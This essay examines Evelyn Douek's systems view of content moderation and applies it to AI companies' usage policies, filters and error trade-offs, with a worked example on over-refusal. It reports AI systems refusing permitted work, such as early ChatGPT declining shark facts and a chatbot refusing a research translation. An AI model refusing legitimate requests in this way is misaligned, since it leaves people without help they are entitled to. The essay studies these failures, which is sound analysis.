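# Evelyn Douek on Content Moderation and the Governance of Generative AI Outputs

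## Who Evelyn Douek is and how she thinks about content moderation

Evelyn Douek is a legal scholar who studies how governments and technology companies regulate online speech. She trained and briefly practised as a lawyer in Australia, then earned a doctorate at Harvard in 2022. She has taught at Stanford Law School since that year and became an associate professor there in 2025. Most of her early articles are about the rules social media companies make for their users, while many of her recent ones are about the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that stops the government from restricting speech. From 2019 to 2022 she co-hosted *Arbiters of Truth*, the legal site Lawfare's podcast series on online information. From 2022 to 2024 she hosted Stanford Law School's *Moderated Content*, a podcast about the public and private regulation of what people see and do online, with Alex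 Stamos, who had dealt with election interference at Facebook in 2016.

Douek has said little on record about generative AI (models that return text, images, audio or video to a user). Her May 2026 CV lists no article on the subject. The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre where she is a faculty associate, lists her writing and press appearances up to March 2025, and none concerns generative AI. The closest is a January 2020 podcast in which she discussed deepfakes, realistic fake recordings produced by software, with the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. Her known remarks on generative AI come from *Moderated Content*, in conversation with Stamos and the show's guests. A search for interviews, press quotations and papers from 2025 and 2026 found nothing more, though it may have missed talks or podcasts. Readers therefore have to infer her views on AI companies'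 rules mostly from her work on social media, especially *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), a long article in the Harvard Law Review.

### How a post gets moderated

Content moderation is the making and enforcing of rules about what people may say or show on a service. Gillespie and Aufderheide define it broadly to include behaviour as well as content, and human labour, technology and appeal procedures as well as rules. "Trust and safety" refers to both the profession and the company departments that write and enforce such rules and handle abuse. Charlotte Willner, who built the first safety operations team at Facebook, talked to Douek about the field in Patja, Douek and Willner's *The Professionalization of Content Moderation* (2022), an episode of *Arbiters of Truth*. Jackson (2025), in *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, reported that many scholars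 and advocates think the profession has reached a turning point, mostly for the worse.

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a topless woman at a demonstration to a social network that bans pornography. A policy team wrote the ban long before the upload, and engineers built software to apply it. The software acts first. It may compare the file's hash, a short digital fingerprint, with a database of images the company has already banned, and it may also estimate whether the picture shows nudity. HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) explains that algorithms sort most material and pass unclear or sensitive cases to human moderators. The photograph can also reach a moderator if other users report it.

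The moderator then has to decide whether the picture is a protest or pornography. Klonick (2023) uses this pair of cases in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* to show how much depends on the poster's intent, at a time when many users assumed that computers made all such decisions. If the moderator removes the photograph, its owner can often appeal to another reviewer. On Facebook, a few disputes go further, to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up in 2020 to rule on content appeals.

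### The picture Douek wants to replace

This sequence resembles a legal system, with the policy team as the legislature, the moderators as trial judges, and appeals that go up a hierarchy. Douek calls this the standard picture of content moderation, and she attacks it in her article.

She explained the attack in plain language in March 2022, when Hendrix (2022) interviewed her on *The Sunday Show* about a draft then titled "Content Moderation as Administration". She said that lawyers have dominated the debate, and that speech disputes make them think of the famous First Amendment cases, in which the state tries to silence one person over one message and the case reaches the Supreme Court. In her account, the companies know that this picture is incomplete but encourage it because regulation modelled on it would not reach far into the rest of their business. Content moderation does resemble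 the legal system in some ways. According to Lawfare, Facebook and YouTube first moderated with guidance as loose as "Feel bad? Take it down", then adopted detailed written rules to cope with their growth. Mark Zuckerberg likened the Oversight Board to a Supreme Court.

Her main complaint is that the picture omits most of the work of moderation. In *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (Pluralistic, 2022), a summary of the draft, the writer Cory Doctorow writes that Facebook removed 933 million pieces of content in 2021. That is nearly 1,800 a minute, and software makes the vast majority of such decisions.

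Many content moderation decisions have little to do with what a post says. After the 2016 US election, companies began to remove groups of accounts for how they behaved. Much of the material from Russian influence operations was harmless in itself (Douek mentions Bernie Sanders colouring books), but the people behind it misrepresented who they were and coordinated to push particular posts. Security teams, separate from the moderators, run these removals and keep their methods secret so that attackers cannot adapt. Spam filters delete far more, with almost no public argument.

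Other decisions begin outside the company. Platforms rely on fact-checkers, and during the pandemic they deferred to the World Health Organization on what counted as misinformation. They share a database of terrorist images and receive tips from governments. A company can also leave a post up but show it to hardly anyone. Someone who sees only the post and the written rule cannot detect any of this.

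Douek's alternative is systems thinking, which means judging moderation by the design and overall performance of the system rather than by individual decisions. In her view, the most important choices come before anyone posts anything. They include what the ranking software amplifies, how easily users can report a post, which languages the fact-checkers cover, and which way the software should err, a question she had addressed the year before in *Governing Online Speech* (2021).

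The slogan for this idea is "everything is content moderation". Douek discussed the phrase, and what a systems approach would involve, in a July 2023 podcast interview, Tech Mirror's *Everything is Content Moderation* (2023). She had given Hendrix an example the previous year. Twitter began asking people who were about to share an article they had not opened whether they wanted to read it first. They could ignore the prompt, but by Twitter's figures 40% more people opened the article. Twitter had changed what circulated without removing anything or judging any post.

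### Why more appeals do not repair the system

Lawmakers who accept the standard picture tend to favor the protections that courts offer: notice of the rule, reasons for the decision, and an appeal, preferably to a human. Douek thinks these rights produce "accountability theatre". She found them in Florida's and Texas's platform laws, several bills before Congress, and the European Union's Digital Services Act.

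Part of her reasoning is about who appeals. In one of its quarterly reports, the Oversight Board counted twenty times as many appeals from people whose own posts Facebook had removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. Douek told Hendrix that nothing suggests Facebook is twenty times worse at taking posts down than at leaving them up. People simply care more about their own posts. A company that learned about its mistakes from appeals would therefore hear a lot about wrongful removals and very little about the harm it had missed. In some places it would hear nothing. Before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, much of the talk took place in private groups whose members were content to break the rules together and had no reason to report one another.

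The remedy is also small. A successful appeal restores one post, and the software or training that caused the error goes on to make the same error elsewhere. It is often late as well: a draft of the Digital Services Act required companies to keep appeals open for six months, by which time, she remarked, the world has moved on. Nor does she accept that a human reviewer will be more accurate than a machine. She wanted to see data for that, since "humans are pretty fallible too", and she regarded automated tools as indispensable at this scale. (AI came up in the interview only in this role, as a tool for moderating what people post.)

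Explanations for single decisions have a similar weakness. Companies publish reports that count their removals, but Douek, who had read many of them, said they didn't help her tell whether the rules were working. Pluralistic also cites the draft's point that a fix for one user can make things worse for the group, as when longer hearings slow down enforcement for everybody else.

The twenty-to-one figure is good evidence that appeals give a skewed sample of a company's errors, but weaker evidence that appeals are useless, because a skewed sample can still expose a fault. Douek partly concedes this. She accepts that an individual error may be a sign of a wider problem, but denies that correcting the error does anything to fix that problem.

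### The reforms

The article's proposals move regulation upstream. The table sets them out as Pluralistic, Klonick and Douek's interview with Hendrix describe them.

| Reform | What it would require | Failure it is meant to catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separation of functions | A wall between staff who enforce the rules and staff whose success depends on growth, advertising or lobbying | Executives or lobbyists overriding enforcement decisions |
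| Disclosure of outside contacts | Reports on dealings with fact-checkers and other outside decision-makers, and on how often and why governments ask for removals | Outside influence that is invisible in any single removal |
| Record keeping | Data on how the company reaches decisions, where its errors cluster, and how well labels, reduced distribution and design changes work | Reports that count removals without showing whether enforcement works |
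| Annual plans and compliance reports | A public account of each rule's purpose, how the company will enforce it and what might go wrong | Improvised policy, with no record for anyone to review later |
| Quality assurance and audits | Regular checks of performance against some measure of quality | Companies boasting of ever larger removal numbers |
| Aggregated claims | Joint review of all adverse decisions under one rule over a set period | Faults that look like isolated mistakes when each user appeals alone |
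| An outside complaints channel | A regulator able to investigate, and to punish failures to disclose | Promises that nobody outside the company can check |

Douek's support for separation of functions best shows her reasoning. Press reports based on internal Facebook documents had described another arm of the company interfering with decisions moderators had already made. An appeal might undo that interference for the few users who pursued one. Douek would rather prevent company lobbyists from reaching moderators, as the law already separates conflicting roles inside banks and government agencies.

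Her proposals are deliberately procedural. She argues that the government in the United States could not constitutionally tell a platform what error rate to achieve or which kind of error to favour. She has the same doubt about the part of the Digital Services Act that makes companies assess the risks their services pose to society, because somebody then has to decide which speech endangers society. The plans she proposes would cover only the risks to a company's enforcement of its own rules. She liked Twitter's reading prompt but would not write it into law, because most platforms have no retweet button, the effect might fade, and smaller competitors might struggle with the cost.

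### Straw men, paperwork and state pressure

Klonick, whose 2018 article *The New Governors* is one of the works Douek criticises, replied that the standard picture is a straw man. Douek illustrates it with eight scholarly works, and Klonick returns to several of them to show that they already describe automation, outside influence and trade-offs. For example, Douek cites a 2012 book by Rebecca MacKinnon for comparing Facebook's staff to lawmakers, judge, jury and police, but the same passage describes how the company combines automated software with human review. Klonick also finds no evidence that scholars, rather than journalists or the lawmakers themselves, led legislators to fixate on single posts.

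These are fair criticisms of the article's claim to novelty, but they barely weaken its description of moderation, which Klonick largely shares. Klonick also argues persuasively that a systems thinker should keep individual appeals as one part of the system, and Douek's own aggregated claims would need individual decisions to aggregate.

Ari Waldman, in a warm review of the draft for Jotwell, warned that the reforms could lead to managerialism and performative compliance, since a company can appoint the officers, file the plan and carry on as before. Klonick goes further, citing the management scholar Ethan Bernstein's finding that observing factory workers more closely can lead them to hide more of what they do. Plans and audits might then add to the theatre that Douek complains of. Douek admits that "quality" in moderation is a contested idea but argues that "the only thing worse than trying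 to define 'quality' is not trying." Klonick also disagrees with this, because she thinks it would be worse to give a government agency unlimited authority to enforce an undefined standard on its citizens' speech.

Douek had addressed both worries in the interview with Hendrix, a year before Klonick's reply. She acknowledged that critics call this style of regulation weak, but answered that the First Amendment rules out most stronger regulation. She also found it unsatisfactory to leave everything to the market when Facebook and Twitter make more speech decisions in a minute than the government makes in a year. She argued that modest disclosure would at least teach regulators how the systems work, and could be a step toward "more prescriptive rules or industry standards". She shares the concern about state pressure and wants government involvement in removals to be public.

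The two parts of that answer are in tension. The plans are worth having despite their weakness, partly because firmer standards may follow, but Klonick fears firmer standards from a government agency. Douek's safeguard is to hold each company only to its own rules. This limits what an agency could demand, but it also lets a company write rules so vague that it can hardly break them.

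## AI companies' usage policies as a form of content moderation

An AI company, like a social network, writes its own rules and decides how strictly to enforce them. Its usage policy sets out what its model may produce and what users may do with the output. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the late-2024 policies of 14 consumer tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They concluded that the companies had modelled these policies on the older rules of online communities. Every tool except NovelAI restricted the same four broad kinds of material: harmful content, content that violates privacy or copyright, misleading content, and sexual or violent content.

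AI companies' rules cover more than a social network's, which regulate what people post. An AI company regulates the prompt a user types, the output the model returns and often what the user later does with that output.

### Where a company can control an output

A company can intervene earliest in the training data, the text and images from which a model learns, by removing material so that the model has less of it to imitate. Companies don't always manage this. In a February 2024 episode of Moderated Content, *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, Douek and Stamos talked to David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who had found child sexual abuse material in a major dataset used to train AI models.

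The company then trains the model's behaviour by having people or other models grade sample answers and adjusting the model toward those that scored well. OpenAI told users in its usage policy that it trains its models "to refuse harmful instructions". After training, the company can still add written instructions to each request, and staff can change these without retraining the model.

Filters are separate programs that inspect the prompt before the model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it. Gao and colleagues found automated detection in seven of the 14 policies and human review in five. A blocked prompt usually produces an error or a warning, while the image generator DreamStudio blurs the finished picture. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Albergotti (2022) pointed out in *Breakthrough AI tools still rely on old school moderation techniques* that much of this technology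 is old. In August 2023, Google reported soaring demand from model builders for Perspective, its free moderation tool. The podcast's show notes, collected in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Moderated Content*, described Perspective as blunt, biased and prone to flagging acceptable material.

A company can also warn, suspend or ban the user, and it sets the terms for access to the model. If it offers the model only through its own website or servers, it can cut a customer off. If it publishes the model for download, anyone can run a copy without its filters or bans. Sites that host downloadable models also have rules. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) traces those of Hugging Face, whose August 2022 policy had guidelines for comments but no stated principles for judging models. By August 2023, the policy included a list of restricted content and a term borrowed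 from Facebook, "coordinated inauthentic behaviour".

| Control | Nearest equivalent on a social platform | Where the match is loose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Checking uploads against a database of banned images | The check stops a known file, but a model can compose things that were never in its data |
| Training of behaviour | Training moderators, and the software that copies their decisions | Moderators judge other people's posts, while the model writes the answer itself |
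| Written instructions | The moderators' internal handbook | Users can sometimes talk a model out of its instructions |
| Filters | Automated detection of banned posts | Very little: the technique is the same, applied to prompts as well as results |
| Account bans | Account bans | The user loses a tool, and not necessarily an audience |
| Terms of access | An app store's rules for the apps it carries | The terms cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded |

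When somebody posts an output online, the platform's rules also apply to it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined 40 social platforms and found 15 whose policies did not mention AI-generated content, although their ordinary rules still covered it. Twelve of the 14 AI tools also have rules about distributing or reusing outputs, but the companies have little practical power to enforce them.

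### Four episodes from the podcast

Douek and Stamos first discussed ChatGPT in a December 2022 episode of Moderated Content. Douek opened the episode with the Twitter Files, a release of Twitter's internal messages, according to Stanford Law School's transcript. The show notes list recipes and funny film scripts among ChatGPT's uses, and misinformation and tips for getting away with crimes among its abuses. None of OpenAI's rules appear in the notes. The notes are unsigned, and the programme credits a researcher, John Perrino, with helping to prepare it, so this assessment cannot be attributed to Douek.

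In March 2023, Midjourney enforced its rules by banning Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative journalism collective Bellingcat. Higgins had used Midjourney to generate images of Donald Trump's arrest and what might follow it. Courthouse News' *Wish fulfillment paradox* (2023) describes the series, which he posted on Twitter while the country waited to see whether prosecutors would indict Trump. The show notes called the ban "further proof that everything is a content moderation issue" and joked that the pictures had convinced more people of an AI apocalypse than of an arrest.

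The notes do not identify the rule Higgins broke. Midjourney's guidelines, in the version Gao and colleagues collected in 2024, prohibited images and prompts that are "inherently disrespectful, aggressive, or otherwise abusive", which could cover most political satire. The ban is hard to defend as part of a system of moderation, because Midjourney's own software had generated every picture and banning one customer would not stop it from generating the same thing for another.

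A week later the subject was Midjourney's refusal to generate any images of Xi Jinping, China's leader. *How AI is Unlocking Creativity* (Schneider, 2022) had covered the restriction the previous October, but the company's explanation, which the Washington Post had reported, was new. Midjourney said that it wanted to minimise drama, that political satire in China was "pretty not okay", and that giving people in China access to the tool mattered more than letting anyone make satire with it.

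In Moderated Content's *MC Weekly Update 4/3*, Douek told the story and sarcastically called Midjourney's explanation a beautiful articulation of free speech principles. She expected every such tool to run into moderation problems, with "no guarantees that anyone thoughtful is going to be deciding the principles". Stamos called the explanation the worst quote on trust and safety he had heard from the head of an AI company. He advised Midjourney to hire people to work out its fundamental rules, and thought it was ridiculous to believe that anyone could stop such a complex model from ever offending the Chinese Communist Party. Douek was slightly kinder, suggesting that the company might only be "saying the quiet part loud", since the wish to avoid drama had governed many trust and safety decisions over the years.

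She ended with pictures of Xi at a pride parade. Midjourney's rule limited only its own customers, and people had responded to the story by making these pictures with a different image model, Stable Diffusion.

Douek discusses enforcement most in the September 2023 episode, Stanford Law School's *MC “Weekly” Update 9/6*. OpenAI had a rule against political campaigns using ChatGPT to produce material aimed at particular groups of voters, but The Washington Post asked for such material and got it. Douek said that she tried it herself the next day, with the same result. She concluded that "the rule that you have is actually the rule that you enforce".

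Stamos objected to the rule itself, arguing that providers should promise nothing about political content because they cannot keep the promise and because press stories about unpleasant outputs push them into refusing useful work. His example was a Microsoft chatbot that declined to translate a text because it was antisemitic, even though a person researching antisemitism may need the translation. He added that a sensible campaign would run an open model on its own machines rather than use ChatGPT, which would leave a record that a court could subpoena.

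Douek completely agreed. The research they had discussed that year showed that political persuasion is very hard, she said, so people were overhyping the danger. She complained that companies "try and have it both ways" by taking credit for a responsible policy that they do not enforce. She did not say that OpenAI should drop the rule, though either dropping it or enforcing it would have answered her complaint.

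The hosts drew a slightly stronger conclusion than the tests support. The tests show that nothing in the model or its filters blocked the material. But neither the Post's reporters nor Douek were running a campaign, so the results don't show what OpenAI would have done about an account that belonged to a real one. The rule depends on who is asking and why, and a single request seldom reveals either. Social platforms had the same difficulty with influence operations, which they police by looking at how accounts behave.

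### Applying the systems reforms to OpenAI

Douek has not published a plan for regulating AI companies. This section applies the reforms in her Harvard article to OpenAI, using evidence on the company's rules up to 2025.

Gao and colleagues found OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT in its terms of service, usage policy and service terms. OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The researchers also looked for the reasons behind the rules, but across all 14 tools they found little beyond general statements about user safety and responsible development. Under Douek's proposed annual plans, OpenAI would have had to state what harm it feared when it wrote the campaign rule, how it meant to recognise a campaign and how often it expected to fail. Writing this down might have revealed the gap before a newspaper reported it.

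It is harder to find out who can override the rules. The policies mostly put responsibility for moderation on the customer. Of the 14 policies, 13 disclaimed responsibility for outputs in some way, and 12 made users liable for both their inputs and the outputs. These terms don't show whether a sales team can have a filter loosened for a large client. Douek's separation between enforcement and commercial staff would need to cover more people at an AI company than at a social network, because an edit to the model's written instructions can change its answers to everyone at once, and there may be no individual decision for an executive to interfere with.

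Douek's proposal to disclose government contacts would also miss restrictions that companies adopt without being asked. Midjourney's Xi ban may be one example, since neither host mentioned a request from Beijing. If the company was guessing what would cause trouble, a register of official requests would not have included the ban.

According to one published figure, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of US political campaigns before election day in 2024. Like the removal totals in social media transparency reports, this figure does not show how many such requests got through or how many of the refused ones were harmless. OpenAI could sample the prompts and answers, which pass through its own systems, to measure both kinds of error and publish the rates. This is roughly what Douek means by quality assurance.

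Outsiders can check some things more easily on AI tools than on a social network. Anyone with an account can repeat the Post's experiment. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) systematically audited OpenAI and DeepSeek models and found changes in refusals that the companies had not announced. By contrast, Sol Messing, a former Twitter data scientist, told Douek and Stamos that Twitter wanted half a million dollars a year for enough data to audit its ranking algorithm. But the companies behind all 14 AI tools forbid users to get around the tools' restrictions, so a researcher who probes for weak points risks a ban. An outside test also shows how a model responds to the tester, but only the company, or a regulator with access to its logs, can know what millions of other people are asking for.

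### How outputs differ from posts

Dave Willner helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI. In a March 2024 talk at Harvard, whose transcript Iyer (2024) published in *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*, he divided moderation into values, meaning what the rules should be, and classification, meaning the sorting of material under them. He thinks people argue about values because everyone has some, while most failures come from bad classification. He said that twelve full-time Facebook staff with a year's experience separately sorted suspected child abuse images into those to report and those not to report, and agreed about 40% of the time.

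In his view, AI companies have inherited this problem. Training a model's behaviour depends on somebody sorting good answers from bad ones, and filters sort prompts and outputs. "It's all the same stuff," he says. When ChatGPT first launched, it would not give users facts about sharks, which OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI had trained the model to avoid planning or graphically describing violence, and the model generalised that training far too widely.

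The shark case supports him, but the Xi ban does not, because Midjourney could easily recognise requests for pictures of Xi and the fault lay in its decision to ban them. Willner expects more fights about values as classification gets better. He had reason to expect that improvement, since he and a few engineers needed only a week or two to get GPT-4 to match his own moderation decisions more than 90% of the time. He also pointed out that policy writers can now reword a rule and see at once how the decisions change, whereas before they had to guess how thousands of moderators would read it. That would make Douek's demand for testing much easier to meet.

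Other parts of the comparison fit less well. A post has an author who is not the platform. A chatbot's answer has no such third party: the user supplies a request and the company's model composes the reply. Gao and colleagues note that users cannot fully control what comes back and may get prohibited material without wanting it, which sits awkwardly with the clauses that make them solely liable. It also weakens the usual case for moderating leniently, that a platform should hesitate before silencing someone. A refusal may frustrate the person asking, but it removes nothing that anyone has already said. (Whether Section 230, the US law that protects services from liability for other people's content, covers such answers is a separate legal question.)

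Most outputs are also private. Social networks rely heavily on users to report bad posts, yet only five of the 14 AI policies explained how to report problematic outputs in general, and six mentioned copyright complaints. Better reporting buttons would have limited effect, because someone who asks for a scam letter and receives a good one has no reason to complain, and the victim never sees the conversation. Douek made the same observation about the private groups where people talked before the attack on the Capitol.

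Complaints therefore give a lopsided picture, which affects the research too. For the second half of their study, Gao and colleagues collected 1,123 relevant Reddit posts, with more than 33,000 comments, and analysed a random portion. Users described many successful blocks of malicious requests, but also unjustified blocks, with vague explanations and little help afterwards. The posts are decent evidence that the frustrations are real, but they can't show how common those frustrations are or how often harmful requests succeed, because people who got what they wanted had less reason to post.

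Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable answer once and a prohibited one the next time. According to a summary of the study from the University of Chicago, users complained that identical requests got different results, sometimes apparently depending on the account. An appeal makes little sense under these conditions. Only five of the 14 policies clearly set out an appeal short of legal action, and most of those appeals concerned account restrictions. DreamStudio told customers with blurred pictures to try again with a different prompt. A company can report how often its model breaks a rule, but a single answer reveals very little about that rate. Douek argued that social media moderation is a matter of error rates, and this seems even more clearly true of chatbots.

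Parts of Douek's approach to social media also don't apply directly to generative AI. Much of it concerns how posts spread, but only one user sees a chatbot's private answer. Changing how posts are ranked, or prompting users to read an article before sharing it, can't have any effect until someone posts the answer elsewhere.

### Would clearer rules help?

*Content Moderation's Legalism Problem* (Roth, 2023) explains what can go wrong when people demand precise rules and hold a company to them, which is an obvious response if a company's real policy is the one it enforces. At Twitter, where Yoel Roth led the site integrity team, the public policy banned posts that set out to shame or degrade people, but an internal rule required several mild insults before moderators would act. When the Trump White House asked Twitter to remove a three-word insult by the model Chrissy Teigen, staff debated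 whether its grammar made it one insult or three.

A more serious case followed in 2022, when the account Libs of TikTok posted false claims about hospitals that treated transgender children, and the hospitals received bomb threats. Twitter's hate policy protected transgender people but not their doctors, whom the posts attacked, so executives overruled Roth's team and let the account stay. Roth agrees with Douek that platforms must do better than "trust us, we know it when we see it", but he calls such demands a double-edged sword because strict rules also protect abusers who learn to stay just inside them.

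This is only partly an argument against Douek, who had also criticised legalism in *The Siren Call of Content Moderation Formalism*. *Is Social Media a Threat to Democracy?*, a 2022 review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, summarises her case against bodies such as the Oversight Board that imitate courts and issue precedents. She argues that there is too much speech for them to handle, and that the companies behind them make money from the speech being judged. She and Roth disagree about the remedy. Roth wants staff to have more discretion, and proposes a public editor, a role borrowed from newspapers, to explain hard decisions and argue with the company from inside. Douek puts more trust in records and audits.

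Twitter counted insults partly because large numbers of moderators had to reach the same answer. Willner reckons a human moderator can work from five or six pages of rules and the largest AI models from hundreds. An AI company could therefore give its model a broad standard with a long explanation, and get closer to the judgment Roth wanted. The public editor also looks more practical with AI. Roth concedes that no one could explain each of the nearly 2.2 billion enforcement actions Meta took in early 2023, but a single instruction to a model can apply to many conversations, and one explanation could cover them all.

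The drawback of broad standards is that they are difficult to audit. Anyone could quickly confirm that Midjourney would not draw Xi Jinping. If the company had instead told its model to use good judgment about political satire, the results might well have been better, but an outsider would have struggled to show that the company was breaking its own rule.

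## Wrongful refusals, missed harms and the choice between them

In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people from profiting from the pandemic. The rule was clear and anyone could check it, but Facebook's software blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for medical workers and let through advertisements from scammers. Douek opens *Governing Online Speech*, her 2021 article in the Columbia Law Review, with this ban because it led to both kinds of error. The volunteers' posts were false positives, acceptable posts that a system blocks, and the scammers' advertisements were false negatives, posts that break the rule but get through. A chatbot produces a false positive when it refuses a request that its own rules allow, which researchers call over-refusal.

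### Errors as part of the rule

Douek calls the older way of thinking about online speech "posts-as-trumps", after the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that rights trump other interests. Someone who thinks this way decides what category of speech a single post belongs to, then protects or removes it accordingly. This approach comes from First Amendment law, where courts would almost always rather let harmful speech through than punish speech that deserves protection. A platform that copied this preference would soon fill with spam and pornography.

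She proposes two other principles, and argues that the large platforms already follow both without admitting it. Proportionality means that a company may restrict speech to protect something else, such as safety or privacy, if it can justify the restriction and goes no further than necessary. Probability means that a company will make some mistakes in enforcing any rule, so it has to decide what error rate to tolerate and which kind of error it prefers.

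Her argument for probability is partly arithmetic. At Facebook's scale, even a tiny error rate produces an enormous number of mistakes, and this would be true even if every question had a clear answer and moderators had unlimited time.

Automating moderation changes the errors but doesn't eliminate them. A program that compares uploads with a list of banned files will block terrorist footage in a news report, because the footage matches, and will miss altered copies. Users uploaded at least 800 visually distinct versions of the Christchurch mosque shooting video to Facebook. Programs that predict whether a new post breaks a rule have broader faults, including biases and blind spots about language. Douek cites a study for the European Parliament which found that, at a given level of technology, a company can usually reduce false negatives only by accepting more false positives.

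When companies write a rule, they choose which kind of error to risk more. Facebook took nearly a year to ban white nationalism, largely because its staff were working out what other speech the ban would cover. According to Stamos, whom Douek quotes, policy teams test proposed rules on random samples of posts and compare the false positives. Governments make this choice too, usually without saying so. When they pass a law that gives a platform an hour to remove something, they are in effect choosing over-removal, because only software can work that fast.

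Douek wants companies to make these choices in public. Her best example of candour is from the start of the pandemic, when platforms sent their moderators home and warned that the software replacing them would make more mistakes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that is normally very critical of automated moderation, accepted this as a temporary measure. But that was one organisation's reaction in an emergency, and Douek admits that the mistakes seemed less acceptable once they happened. Spam filters are probably a better precedent. They regularly block legitimate email, and early critics worried about free speech, but almost everyone now accepts the errors because the filters have improved and the alternative is worse.

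Douek is impatient with journalists who treat each mistake as a scandal. In an interview with WIRED, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *On Social Media, American-Style Free Speech Is Dead* (2021), she called the hope of imposing order on all human expression "a pipe dream".

### What it costs to remove too much

A company that can detect something soon faces demands to remove it. In the WIRED article *More Content Moderation Is Not Always Better*, Douek (2021) summarized this as "Can moderate implies ought to moderate" and complained that people too often ignore the collateral damage.

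Douek (2025) gives a detailed example from the pandemic in *The Politics and Perverse Effects of the Fight Against Online Medical Misinformation*. Platforms usually refused to judge whether claims were true, but they began by making a narrow exception for false claims that put people in direct physical danger, such as advice to swallow a harmful "cure". Politicians wanted them to remove more, and the exception grew. Some platforms removed claims that 5G phone networks were spreading the virus, and for about four months Facebook banned the claim that the virus was man-made, while Twitter and YouTube allowed it.

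Douek thinks the platforms eventually removed posts without the justification they started with. Someone who swallows a fake cure doesn't know the risk, but someone who burns down a phone mast over 5G knows they are destroying property. She would still have platforms remove posts that recommend a harmful or useless treatment for a deadly disease, but leave up the claims about 5G and the origin of the virus. She would also hold advertisements to a stricter standard than ordinary posts.

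When platforms remove more content, some of what they remove will turn out to be true or useful. Douek argues that removal can do harm even when platforms make no such mistakes. People trust expert opinion partly because they can watch it survive challenges, so they may start to suspect the experts when a platform removes those challenges. Removal can also make a claim more attractive by turning it into forbidden knowledge, a point she takes from the researcher Renée DiResta.

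This second harm is plausible, but Douek doesn't show how large it is. Trust in scientists fell during the pandemic, but there are many possible reasons, and the platforms have not released the data that might isolate the effect of removals. She notes that research has mostly not supported a similar fear, that correcting a falsehood makes people believe it more. For the harm done by misinformation itself, she cites an estimate that it may have led as many as 12 million Americans to forgo vaccination and caused about 300 deaths a day.

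Douek's reasoning about social media needs some adjustment before it can apply to chatbots. She defends tolerance on social media because people go there to argue and to make sense of events together. A person who asks a chatbot about a drug dose gets a private answer that nobody else can dispute, often from a system that has more information about the subject than they do. That is closer to a conversation with a doctor, and Douek thinks it "somewhat fantastical" to suggest that more speech is the remedy for false speech in an exam room. An AI company could reasonably be strict about doses and relaxed about the origin of the virus, where refusing to answer would affect trust much as removing a post does.

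### An example with numbers

The following figures are invented for illustration and are not Douek's. Suppose a chatbot receives a billion requests, of which a million break the rules. Its maker can use no filter, a loose filter that catches 80% of the bad requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the good ones, or a strict filter that catches 95% of the bad requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones.

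| | Strict filter | Looser filter | No filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad requests stopped | 950,000 | 800,000 | 0 |
| Bad requests missed (false negatives) | 50,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Good requests blocked (false positives) | 9,990,000 | 999,000 | 0 |
| Total errors | 10,040,000 | 1,199,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of refusals that are right | about 9% | about 44% | none made |

About ten out of every eleven of the strict filter's refusals are wrong, even though it refuses only 1% of good requests. Good requests outnumber bad ones by 999 to one, so that 1% is about ten times the number of bad requests.

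A laboratory test can easily hide this. If the company tried the strict filter on 1,000 good requests and 1,000 bad ones, the filter would refuse 950 bad requests and only ten good ones, so 99% of its refusals would be right. The filter is the same in both cases, but the mixture of requests is different, and that mixture also varies between services. On a service where one request in ten broke the rules, about 91% of the strict filter's refusals would be right.

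The company has to decide how bad each kind of error is, because having no filter would produce the fewest errors. Moving from the looser filter to the strict one stops another 150,000 bad requests and blocks another 8,991,000 good ones, or about 60 good requests for each extra bad one. The strict filter is better only if missing one bad request does more harm than wrongly refusing about 60 good ones.

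Hardly anyone would accept that trade-off if the bad requests are for rude limericks, but many people would if they are for convincing messages to defraud pensioners. The harm from refusing good requests also varies. A novelist who has to reword a scene loses a minute, but a refusal may matter much more to a nurse who needs to know what dose of a drug is dangerous. A single filter setting is unlikely to be right for all subjects, and a company can choose a separate one for each.

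Douek gives the example of Cloudflare, which provides services to websites and offered them a tool that compares uploaded images with known child sexual abuse material. Cloudflare had to decide how close a match should count. Requiring a very close match would miss altered images, but accepting looser ones would produce false reports that could swamp the people who investigate abuse. Flagging more images therefore isn't always better, even when nearly everyone wants the material gone. Cloudflare let each site set its own threshold, reasoning that this would catch more abuse than one standard for everyone.

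Better technology can reduce both kinds of error at once. According to the show notes in My Podcast Data, by September 2023 Stamos had been testing moderation tools based on GPT-4 with his students, and his optimism surprised Douek. Even with a better filter, someone would still have to decide how to balance wrongful refusals against missed harms.

### Errors inside the model

Google's Jigsaw unit designed Perspective, a free tool that scores text for toxicity, to assess comments written by people. OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others have used it to test their language models and make them less toxic, according to Slashdot's *Google's Jigsaw Was Fighting Toxic Speech With AI*, which summarises a Fast Company report. Researchers and Jigsaw itself worried that the models could inherit Perspective's false positives.

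Perspective's users set the score above which they treat a comment as toxic. According to VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, Jigsaw concentrated on reducing false positives at the high thresholds most users choose. A newspaper that sets its threshold badly can change it the next day, but a developer who uses the scores to train a model has a harder job, because the model may learn to avoid whatever Perspective wrongly scores as toxic. If Perspective tends to flag harmless remarks about a minority, for example, the model may become evasive about that minority. Its users will then see a bland answer instead of the refusal a filter would have shown them, and nobody would count that answer as an error.

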